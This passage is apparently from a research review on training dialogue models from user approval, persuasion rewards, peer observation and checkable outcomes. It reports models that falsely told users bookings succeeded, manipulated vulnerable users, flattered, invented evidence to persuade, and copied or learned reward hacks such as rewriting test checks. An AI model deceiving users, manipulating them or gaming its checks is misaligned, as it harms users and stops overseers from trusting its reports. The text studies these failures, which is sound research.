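In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind MATRIX, used people's responses to a chatbot as a sign of approval. They took 3.1 million replies that Meta's BlenderBot had given to real users and trained classifiers to predict how the user would respond, such as whether they would write back at all. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked one. The classifier acted as a critic only in selecting replies, since the team didn't retrain BlenderBot.

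In the table, the lead is the share of comparisons in which crowdworkers favored the selected replies minus the share in which they favored BlenderBot's usual ones. GPT-3.5 labelled replies as controversial or unfriendly.

| What the classifier predicts | Lead, in points | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User writes back | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
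| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User sounds joyful and writes at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Users who write back to argue still count as responding, and the team suspects that some of the selected replies provoked people into answering. Aiming for joy halved the share of controversial replies.

Later work at Meta confirmed that the choice of signal matters, but found happy reactions to be a less safe target than the table suggests. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly on predictions of whether users would mark a reply with a heart. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them in a live test, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Its safety score also fell; users rarely reward even appropriate refusals.

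The same model also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and in some chats it did so on every turn. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have a heart in the training data. The reward model was an inaccurate critic here because it scored a sign that a chat was ending happily as something users wanted more of.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, took a more cautious approach with the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried to predict five user signals and kept two: whether the user continues within ten minutes and whether they give a thumbs-up. They used these only to select training examples, while the main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. Even so, a reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's more than 70% of the time,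 while real users' engagement fell. The team kept this win rate below 65% for later versions, and engagement recovered. The limit guards against a reward model that misjudges engagement, but it doesn't measure whether the engagement is good for the user.

### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It used a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies labelled good or bad and doesn't need contrast pairs.

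In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error. The policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded, so the user's approval was mistaken. In another, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a strong desire to do something harmful, such as using drugs, and rewards encouragement. The policy learned to give the encouragement this user wanted.

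The team wrote these preferences into the simulated users, so the experiment can show how a policy responds to them but not how common they are. In another test of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The policy learned to give those users harmful encouragement and gave everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and toxicity didn't change after training, presumably because the tests contained few of the cues that set off the bad behaviour.

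Safeguards worked only partly. Harmful encouragement persisted even when safety examples made up to three quarters of the training data. The team also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

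Six months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update contained several other changes, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of training on approval.

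*Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare (0.076% for beliefs, the most common kind), but users gave potentially distorting conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and immediately regretted it. Others acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of them showed no regret. A thumbs-up does not distinguish between these cases, and waiting for users to express regret would identify only some of them.

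Both reports support the general warning about approval. Neither describes a model that learned to target vulnerable users, so the evidence for that behavior still comes from simulation.

### Moloch's Bargain: writing for customers, voters and readers

Williams's team made its simulated users prefer bad conduct. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether bad conduct would also spread if the audience just chose what it liked. The title refers to an essay that uses the name Moloch for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

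The policy writes a sales pitch from a product description, a campaign statement from the biography of a candidate for Congress, or a social media post from a news article. Its instructions are to win over the audience while staying faithful to the source. Each output is a single message rather than a conversation, so the audience can't question its claims.

GPT-4o-mini then plays twenty people who compare two messages written from the same source. Each person has a short biography, and one is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They write down their thoughts and choose the product they would buy, the candidate they would vote for or the post they would like. Their choices directly decide which message is better, whereas in RAPO a separate critic interprets the simulated user's reaction.

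El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. One of them, *rejection fine-tuning*, trains the policy to imitate the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning the policy wrote before it. It discards the losing message, much as SOTOPIA-π discards its worse conversations.

*Text feedback* adds a second task, in which the policy reads both messages and learns to predict what each audience member thought of them:

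loss = −log π( m_win | a ) − λ · Σₖ log π( tₖ | a, m₁, m₂ )

Here, a is the source text, m₁ and m₂ are the two messages, m_win is the winner with its reasoning, and tₖ is what audience member k wrote. The weight λ is 1. Suppose most customers choose a pitch for headphones because it mentions the battery life. Rejection fine-tuning makes the whole pitch more likely, including its dull opening. With text feedback, the policy also has to predict the customers' remarks about the battery, which may teach it why they chose the pitch. Weston's 2016 model learned from a teacher's remarks in much the same way.

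The table shows the results of text feedback. The win rate is measured against the untrained model, so 50% would mean no improvement. The last two columns show the share of messages with each problem.

| Setting and model | Win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
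| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | | Populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| | | Unsafe encouragement | 0.98% | 1.37% |

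Nine of the ten rates rose, and the same nine also rose with rejection fine-tuning. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more often and spread less disinformation.

The paper's abstract makes the rises sound larger by giving them as relative increases. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is a rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 4.9-point gain in elections, from Llama with text feedback, with a 22.3% rise in disinformation from a different model, Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. El and Zou kept these pairings in the abstract for ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

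### What the measurements counted

El and Zou measured each problem by giving GPT-4o the source and the message and asking one narrow yes-or-no question. For disinformation, the question was whether the message introduced any number that the source didn't contain. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and a trained model's post said 80, which counts as disinformation. An invented quotation without numbers would not count.

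The populism question covers phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". Many voters would consider these legitimate, but El and Zou argue that such language oversimplifies issues and divides people. The misrepresentation question follows the wording of American consumer law. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, though the description never mentioned the material.

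People checked 20 messages for each question and mostly agreed with GPT-4o, although it missed four of the ten cases of unsafe encouragement. Ten harmless messages per question are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of a few per cent, which would be as high as many of the rates in the table. Changes in the rates are more trustworthy than the rates themselves, provided that false alarms were equally common before and after training.

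Misrepresentation can't explain much of the gain in sales. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose by 0.32 points, so even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, this would account for only 0.32 of the 5.9 points it gained. Qwen's misrepresentation rate also rose, although it hardly won more often. On these figures, misleading claims look more like a side effect of livelier writing than what customers rewarded.

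The customers also saw only the pitches, so any who chose the watch case because they thought it was silicone were mistaken critics. Populist language is a better example of a questionable preference, because the voters could see the language they were choosing.

### Whether simulated audiences behave like people

GPT-4o-mini playing Dorothy may be a poor guide to real shoppers. It spends no money and never receives a disappointing product, and it may rate pitches that resemble its own writing more highly. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language still rose, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3% relative to their original rates. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly, so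 the results for those two behaviors depend on the audience.

They also showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from Llama before training with text feedback and one from after. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the sales training transferred to people, although the significance test treats repeated choices by the same person as independent. The result is weak evidence on whether people reward deception, because with a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches would have been misleading.

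El and Zou add that shoppers may soon let AI agents buy things for them, in which case a simulated customer would closely resemble the real one. They concede that real people know things the simulated audience doesn't and might punish invented facts.

A much larger experiment suggests that people often fail to do so. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The team attributes the added persuasion to the models' ability to find and use information quickly. As in the sales task, the falsehoods may have accompanied a persuasive style without being what made it persuasive.

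### Persuasion over several turns

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) studies conversations in which the other side can answer. Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger Qwen model plays a juror and states its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor models are trained with GRPO, and their reward is essentially the rise in that probability. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so fabrications are easier to identify than in an open debate.

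When a stubborn juror started at a probability of 0.1, the smaller policy raised it by 0.49 before training and by 0.86 after, close to the maximum of 0.9. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Dishonesty was more closely linked to success here than in the sales task. Misrepresentation, false information and pressure on the juror to change its belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with conviction, after allowing for the strength of each case. Logical argument was also associated with conviction, but the reward did not favor it over invention.

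*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) likewise found that as reinforcement learning improved agents' bargaining results, the agents became more deceptive, although they were not explicitly rewarded for deception. Their language stayed bland, and the deception was in their offers.

Some of the prosecutor's inventions may not have been deliberate. When Wei's team asked the policies whether invented claims were facts of the case, policies from later in training accepted more of them. Training the policies to recognise inventions made them almost perfect at it, yet they used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies as before.

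Telling the policy which strategies were forbidden, or first training it on clean examples, helped at the start, but the effect faded during reinforcement learning. Changing the reward worked better. Subtracting 0.3 for each type of forbidden strategy that an auditor found in a conversation cut their number by more than half. The policies still became more persuasive, though less than without the penalty. Starting from clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini further reduced forbidden strategies and increased persuasiveness. Threats and pressure were easier to remove than distortions of the evidence.

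The penalty adds a second critic to judge whether persuasion is acceptable, which is necessary when the preferences being rewarded are harmful. But the same Qwen model serves as both juror and auditor, and the auditor also measured the improvement. Some of that improvement could come from policies that learned to mislead in ways the auditor overlooks.

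## Whether models learn well from watching others

Most of the policies described so far learned from judgments of their own attempts, not by watching others as Bandura's learners do. Four experiments from 2026 examined what language models gain from other agents. Some changed the model's weights through training, so what it learned persisted, while others kept the weights fixed and described other agents in the prompt, so the effect lasted only while that text was there.

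### Training a student to use a teacher

In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) changed the model's weights with a training method based on social meta-learning, a term from child psychology for learning how to learn from other people. The model being trained, Gemma-3-12B, acts as a student and tries to solve an olympiad-level mathematics problem in conversation with a teacher. The teacher is normally a frozen copy of the same model that can also see the correct answer. It comments on each attempt, and the conversation ends when the student gets the answer right or runs out of turns, with a limit of four in training. The reward depends only on whether the student solved the problem.

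The team compared two ways of training on these dialogues. One trained the student to imitate its own turns in the successful dialogues, much like SOTOPIA-π's self-reinforcement. The other applied GRPO to groups of eight dialogues about the same problem, so failed dialogues also made the student less likely to repeat what it had said in them. GRPO did clearly better on 500 new problems. The student trained this way could keep learning from feedback for ten turns, although its training dialogues had at most four. The team also used GRPO to train another student on single answers, with 32 attempts per problem to make up for the shorter texts. That student did about as well on the first turn but fell further behind as the conversation went on.

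Training on mathematics also made the student better at using feedback on programming problems, and training on programming helped with mathematics. After the mathematics training, the student's first attempts at programs were no better than before, but it did better in later turns.

This transfer is some evidence that the student learned more than how to earn its reward by getting the answer from the teacher. In the programming tests, the teacher sees only test cases and the results of running the student's code on them, so it has no solution to reveal. A student that had learned only to extract answers should have gained little.

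A separate test measured how well the student solves mathematics problems when a simulated user reveals each one piece by piece. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | Whole problem at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| GRPO on single answers | 94.4 | 63.7 |
| Imitation of successful dialogues | 93.2 | 67.1 |
| GRPO on dialogues | 94.1 | 69.9 |

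Imitating successful dialogues raised scores on the piecemeal problems by 4.4 points, and GRPO on dialogues raised them by 7.2. The difference can't all be credited to the failed dialogues, because GRPO also trained on attempts the student made during training, while the imitation data came from the student before training.

Neither method taught the student to ask many questions, so the team added a preliminary stage in which useful questions replaced some wrong answers. The same model wrote these questions while able to see the solution, and the student learned to imitate them. After this stage and reinforcement learning, the student was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification on the piecemeal problems.

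So training can make a model better at learning from what another speaker tells it, at least where a program can check the result. But the student only receives comments on its own work. It never sees another student make a mistake and get corrected, and in Bandura's account this kind of observation is what distinguishes social learning from trial and error.

### Learning an unwritten rule

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. A newcomer runs errands in a simulated café or other public place with other agents, six to ten in all. They must all follow one hidden rule, such as leaving only by the left door or moving only on even-numbered turns. The fifty rules are deliberately pointless, so a model can't know them from pretraining. When an agent breaks the rule, a red cross appears beside it for one step.

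The main experiment kept the weights fixed. The model controlling the newcomer had 200 steps to explore, and at each step it wrote down its belief about the rule. It then ran new errands with its last belief in the prompt. By design, the shortest route in every test scene broke the rule.

Claude Opus 5 completed its errands without a violation in 55.3% of tests on the familiar layout, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0%. When the team told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so finding the rule was much harder than following it. People reached 88%, but this figure counts only the best participant for each rule, so it shows only that the tasks are solvable.

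A language-model judge scored how close each belief was to the true rule. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw another agent's violations, and hardly at all after it saw others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but GPT-5.6 Sol kept its belief until one of its own moves was penalized.

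Part of this asymmetry may come from the set-up. The newcomer reads about its own penalties in the prompt, and its memory keeps up to five of them after they drop out of the ten-step history, but it sees other agents' penalties only as crosses in the picture. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence, because watching an agent cross the room and sit down doesn't reveal which door it will leave by.

The run with the 173 moves is harder to excuse, because the model's ten-step history would have included about thirty counterexamples at any time, at roughly three per step. Most of the human participants reported that they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

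Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO, using some rules for training and others of the same type for testing. Training one version to judge whether another agent's move broke the rule raised its accuracy on new rules from 53.4% to 79.9%, but in the full test it still never completed its errands without a violation. A version trained both to judge moves and to choose permitted ones succeeded 13.7% of the time. Even then, its beliefs barely changed when it saw how other agents behaved or what happened to them.

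A model can evidently become a decent critic of others without behaving much better itself. Stable Alignment showed a milder version of this on ordinary questions, where learning to write feedback helped little until the model also learned to write the improved answer.

### Choosing whom to copy

A model might gain by copying its best peers even if it ignores most of what the others do. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) tested this in *From Solo to Social Learning* without changing the models' weights. Their first experiment is a gambling game with ten players and 25 slot machines. Each machine has its own average payoff, which players discover from noisy results. In each of 100 rounds, a player may look at one peer's last choice and payoff before picking a machine. Thinking, looking and playing share a budget of 4,096 tokens, and a player that runs out before choosing a machine earns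 nothing.

The team first checked that looking at peers helps, using a standard algorithm that favours machines with high payoffs but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. A version that also chose which peers to learn from earned 25.68 more over the 100 rounds than the solo version. Much of the gain came from finding good machines sooner.

The gains from looking at peers differed across three language models. For each model, the table compares groups that could look at peers with groups that could not.

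| Model | Change in total reward | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −29.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −41.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −51.9% |

Only GPT-OSS's drop in reward per token is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The other two models got about the same reward as before but used more tokens.

When GPT-OSS had already found machines by itself and then copied another player's, the copied machine was better than its own best find 93.2% of the time. But once everyone could see a good machine, the group settled on it and stopped looking for better ones. Qwen had a simpler problem. It deliberated for so long that it completed only 81.0% of its turns, compared with 98.1% when it played alone.

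Jha and colleagues reserved half the tokens for play, which solved the unfinished turns, and forced players to try a new machine in 15% of their rounds, which made GPT-OSS explore more widely. Neither change made social groups reliably better than solo groups under the same rules. The one partial exception was a variant with an unlimited range of options, where GPT-OSS seemed to gain 0.82 per round from its peers, though the estimate is imprecise. The gain shrank to 0.05 when the payoffs changed every 25 rounds.

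Agents can't improve a slot machine they copy from a peer, so the second experiment used *skill files*, which are written instructions that an agent reads before a task. Groups of five agents practised following complicated instructions, such as requests for answers that met several formal constraints. An agent could revise its own file or copy a peer's and revise that. The models were GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, again with fixed weights.

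At equal cost, the social groups were more accurate than the solo groups by 0.14 percentage points for GPT-OSS and 0.98 points for GLM, but either difference could be due to chance. Copying helped GLM find useful instructions sooner. It also reduced the tokens GPT-OSS used for learning by a third, partly because a copied file already has a score and doesn't need a new evaluation.

However, the groups that could copy ended up with fewer independent ideas. When five GPT-OSS agents worked alone, their final files traced back to 4.83 different first revisions on average, but when they could copy, all five files traced back to the same one. For GLM, the number fell from 5 to 2.33. The files could still differ in their later revisions, but nearly all the progress in a group built on one or two early discoveries.

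Timing also affected the results. When GLM agents had exactly four chances to look at a peer, those that spread them over the whole run finished 2.42 points ahead of those that used them all in the first ten rounds, probably because peers had found something worth copying by the later rounds. Simple rules for when to copy, including one that chose at random, came within about a point of a full solo search while using 76–78% fewer learning tokens. So the information from peers was useful, but the models were poor at deciding when to use it.

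### An accepted cheat

Copying can also spread unwanted behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents were told not to write special code for the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could still cheat, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test required. The 17 experiments used released models with fixed weights, mostly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

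In the team experiments, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted. A program marked an entry "accepted" if the code passed the visible tests, which only cheating code could do. The table gives cheating rates for GPT-5.6 Luna from several of these experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
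| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures for accepted cheats and honest work come from teams that developed freely, so agents that saw a cheat may have had problems that were easier to cheat on. But planted records gave similar results. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The 44% baseline is high because agents in that experiment also read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and had not read it.

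Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop agents from copying it. When a program labeled the cheat "rejected", most agents copied it anyway. An AI reviewer that read the code caught cheats more reliably, approving only 1 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. Vaid suggests two reasons for copying. Agents treat acceptance as permission, and they often cited it in their reasoning. The code also shows them a method that works, which they can still see after it is rejected.

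Warnings from honest teammates worked well only if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

The cheating carried over to a second problem in the same conversation. With no teammates' work in view, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This would be expected with fixed weights, since most of the influence was in the text of the conversation.

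Not every model copied the cheats it saw. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may depend on the setting, because, as Vaid notes, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, small open models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning passed the habit on to stronger models that shared their code and plans.

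In NormGym, by contrast, models learned little from other agents' behaviour, but the observer there has more to work out. A newcomer in the café has to infer a rule from dozens of moves, whereas a programming agent reads a finished solution to its own problem, along with a verdict on it. Models seem to copy a solution that worked much more easily than they work out why others succeed or fail.

### What a successful example teaches

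Contrast training depends on conversations that a critic or a program has already marked as good. Vaid does not settle what happens when a conversation that involves cheating is marked as good and used for training, but an earlier experiment suggests an answer.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used number puzzles in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target and can also edit the program that checks its answer. The team collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and, following common practice, kept every one that passed the check. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions they kept were cheats, such as ones that rewrote the check so that it always passed. The team trained smaller models to imitate all the kept solutions, including the cheats, and then applied GRPO with a reward for passing the check.

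After imitation alone, the models hardly ever cheated, so testing them at that point would have revealed little wrong. During GRPO, some of them came to cheat most of the time. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, but it did not learn to cheat when trained with GRPO without the imitation stage. On ordinary programming problems, the share of cheats among its solutions that passed the visible tests also rose from 3% to 38%. A few bad examples don't have this effect on every model, since Llama-3.1-8B stayed honest throughout.

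When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before imitation and repeated the training, Qwen's cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating, more than under any other remedy they tried. They could identify the cheating because arithmetic has right answers. Nobody can filter negotiations or support conversations as cleanly, and a trick that fools the critic will also pass a filter that relies on the same critic.

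Contrast pairs can make such a trick more prominent. Suppose two versions of the chair negotiation share the same opening. In one, the buyer makes a reasonable offer and waits for a reply. In the other, the buyer announces that both sides have happily agreed on $80, although the seller never agreed. A critic that treats the announcement as true will rank the second version higher. Imitation would spread its update over the whole conversation, including the greeting. Segment-level preference training leaves out the shared opening, so it concentrates on the false announcement and also makes the honest offer less likely. This narrower focus helps only when the critic is right about what made one version better.

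Cheats that the critic catches are less dangerous in training than they were for Vaid's agents, which could see the rejected code and copy it. Training on a contrast pair makes the rejected reply less likely, but this helps only with cheats that the critic recognises.

Removing every solution that cheats may not stop a model from learning to cheat if the training examples include the policy's reasoning. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini solve programming problems with a prompt that encouraged cheating, then threw away every solution that cheated. They trained models on the 146 honest solutions that remained, leaving out the prompt. GPT-4o cheated more often afterwards. Half of the reasoning in the training examples mentioned the test cases, and about a third stated an intention to pass them, so the model had apparently learned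 to think about the tests even though the answers were honest. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after the training, so the effect depends on how often a model cheated before it.

El and Zou also trained their sales models on the reasoning behind each winning pitch. If a model had considered inventing a product feature but decided against it, imitation would reinforce the thought of inventing one along with the honest pitch.

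## Paired worlds and social games: rewarding outcomes that can be checked

Most conversations have no correct answer to check against, but some end in a plan that either works or doesn't. A plan for two colleagues to meet at three fails if one of them will be on a plane then, however friendly the conversation was. Other conversations are part of a game that somebody wins. Two papers from late 2026 use these outcomes as rewards, so that training the policy depends less on a critic's judgments.

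### One scenario, two worlds

For *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 everyday situations in which two agents must agree on a plan. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with tomorrow's client pitch. Both know that Maya is due to present and that Leo may step in only if she can't attend. Only Maya knows whether she can attend and what help she wants.

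Each situation comes in two versions, or *worlds*, which differ in one private fact. For example, in one world Maya can attend, so she should present and Leo should review a slide. In the other she can't, so Leo should present. The team chose the facts so that no plan is right in both worlds. If Leo offers to take over regardless of what Maya tells him, he sounds supportive but fails in the world where she can attend. A stock reply can therefore succeed at most half the time, even if it pleases a critic every time.

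The situations cover six types of task, including splitting a bill, finding a meeting time and approving a request. Sometimes no plan suits both sides and the right result is to decline. In other cases neither agent has the authority to agree, and the request has to go to someone who does.

### Two records and the talk behind them

After the conversation, each agent fills in a form without seeing the other's. The form records whether they agreed, declined or referred the matter, and on what terms. A program checks that the two forms match, that agreeing, declining or referring was the right result for this world, and that the terms satisfy both agents' private conditions. Any plan that meets the conditions passes.

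A bad conversation can still end with correct forms. In one test, Finley and Harper tell each other when they can use a shared table, and their times don't overlap. The untrained model, playing Finley, says they do, and Harper accepts this. The trained model notices a four-minute gap between the two periods, and Harper agrees. Both runs end with the same correct forms, so the program passes both. But after the first conversation, two people would have believed they needed the table at the same time.

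A program would have to understand ordinary speech to catch this, because it would need to recognise a false claim and tell whether anyone corrected it later. Kang and colleagues therefore use a language model as a judge. It reads the conversation and both forms and looks for four faults, quoting evidence for each: an uncorrected factual error, repetition without progress, a form that contradicts what the agents said, and fragments of the form's code in the dialogue. A conversation is a *verified success* if it passes both the program and the judge, so the term covers more than a strictly verified outcome.

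Two expert annotators reviewed 48 conversations. They agreed with the program every time and with the judge 82% of the time. The 82% agreement is less impressive than it looks because the judge rejects most conversations. In a separate sample of 240, it rejected 70%, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have agreed with it 70% of the time. A second model, Kimi-K3, agreed with the judge on 90% of that sample and was more lenient on the rest.

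The team also had the judge rate conversations from thirteen models on SOTOPIA's scale for goal completion. Of those that scored at least 8 out of 10, 36% were not verified successes. The same model gave the ratings and judged the dialogues, so some of these conversations failed because of faults that it found when asked about them specifically but didn't penalise much in a general rating.

### How PaCPO uses the pairs

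The team's training method, Paired-Credit Policy Optimization (PaCPO), assigns credit by comparing the two worlds. The policy plays the same role in both, against a fixed partner. After each of its turns, the policy is prompted, outside the conversation, to say what it would write on the form if the conversation stopped there. A program then checks each tentative plan against both worlds.

Until Maya says whether she can attend, Leo knows the same things in both worlds, so he should have the same plan in both, and it can fit only one. Once she has answered, his plans should differ and each should fit its own world. PaCPO scores the situation after each turn:

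Φ = 0.25 · a + 0.10 · (a − b)

Here a is 1 if the plan works in its own world and 0 if it doesn't, and b is 1 if the plan from the other world would work in this one. The second term counts only once the deciding fact is available to the policy in both conversations. The reward for a turn is the change in Φ since the previous turn. The final turn, in which the policy fills in the form, gets the reward for the whole conversation minus the total given to earlier turns.

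Suppose Leo first asks Maya whether she can attend, and expects her to present until she answers. He then makes a suitable offer, and both conversations end in full success, which scores 1.

| Leo's turn | Reward if Maya can attend | Reward if she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether she can attend | 0.25 | 0 |
| Responds to her answer | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Fills in the form | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

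In the second world, the 0.35 goes to Leo's response, not to the question that made it possible. The question still gets credit because PaCPO runs on PPO, which passes later rewards back to earlier turns. The total reward depends only on how the conversation ends, so the policy can't earn extra by forming good tentative plans and then agreeing to a bad one.

Both conversations in a pair can be good, unlike in segment-level preference training. Comparing them shows whether the policy's plan changes when the facts change.

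Critics still have some influence on the reward. The program's check counts for 0.8 and the judge's for 0.2. The second term of Φ also depends on a separate model call, which determines when the partner has revealed the deciding fact.

### What the training changed

The policy was Qwen3-8B, and an untrained copy of it played the partner. Each method used 384 conversations for training, and the test had 240 tasks.

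| Training | Plan works (program) | Dialogue supports it (judge) | Verified success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.58% | 25.83% | 20.42% |
| PPO | 50.00% | 33.75% | 25.00% |
| GRPO | 52.92% | 31.25% | 26.25% |
| PaCPO | 52.92% | 35.42% | 28.33% |

PaCPO raised verified success by 7.92 percentage points, from 49 tasks to 68. Three other variants of reinforcement learning reached between 21.25% and 24.58%. However, most of PaCPO's improvement was in the part assessed by the judge. Tasks with a supporting dialogue rose by 23, while tasks with a workable plan rose by 8. PaCPO and GRPO produced the same number of workable plans, so PaCPO's lead over GRPO comes entirely from the judge's verdicts.

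The training judge was a smaller Qwen model than the test judge. The two may share preferences, so a policy that learned to score well with the first could also score well with the second. The human check can't rule this out because it pools conversations from the trained and untrained models. In 24 matched pairs of conversations, the annotators found the trained model more helpful in 8 and the untrained model more helpful in 5, a difference that could easily be chance. They judged neither model's help adequate in another 8.

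The evidence that pairing helps is weak. PaCPO beat GRPO by five tasks and PPO by eight, with one training run per method, and GRPO trained on half as many situations because it uses more attempts at each. When two copies of the same trained model talked to each other, PaCPO averaged 28.33% and PPO 27.22% over three repeats, a gap smaller than the variation between repeats. Replacing the other world's plan with a second plan from the same world cut PaCPO's score to 26.25%, a drop of five tasks.

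The gains also varied a lot by type of task:

| Task | Untrained | PPO | PaCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a quantity | 30.0% | 42.5% | 52.5% |
| Approving or referring a request | 37.5% | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| Choosing topics both sides permit | 25.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Finding a shared time slot | 10.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Booking shared equipment | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Dividing a bill or resource | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

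Tasks that involve agreeing on a quantity, such as how many crates of apples to buy, account for 9 of the 19 extra successes. In scheduling tasks, the tentative plans often failed in both worlds, which left PaCPO with nothing to contrast. In tasks about dividing bills and resources, the trained policy produced a workable split 77.5% of the time, but the dialogue rarely supported that split.

The result was clearer for negotiation over camping supplies, where rules alone determine the score. After separate training on that task, the policy reached agreement in 64% of conversations, up from 36%. With ordinary PPO, the figure was 60%, so most of the improvement came from rewarding the outcome and only a little from the pairing.

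### Winning games of hidden roles

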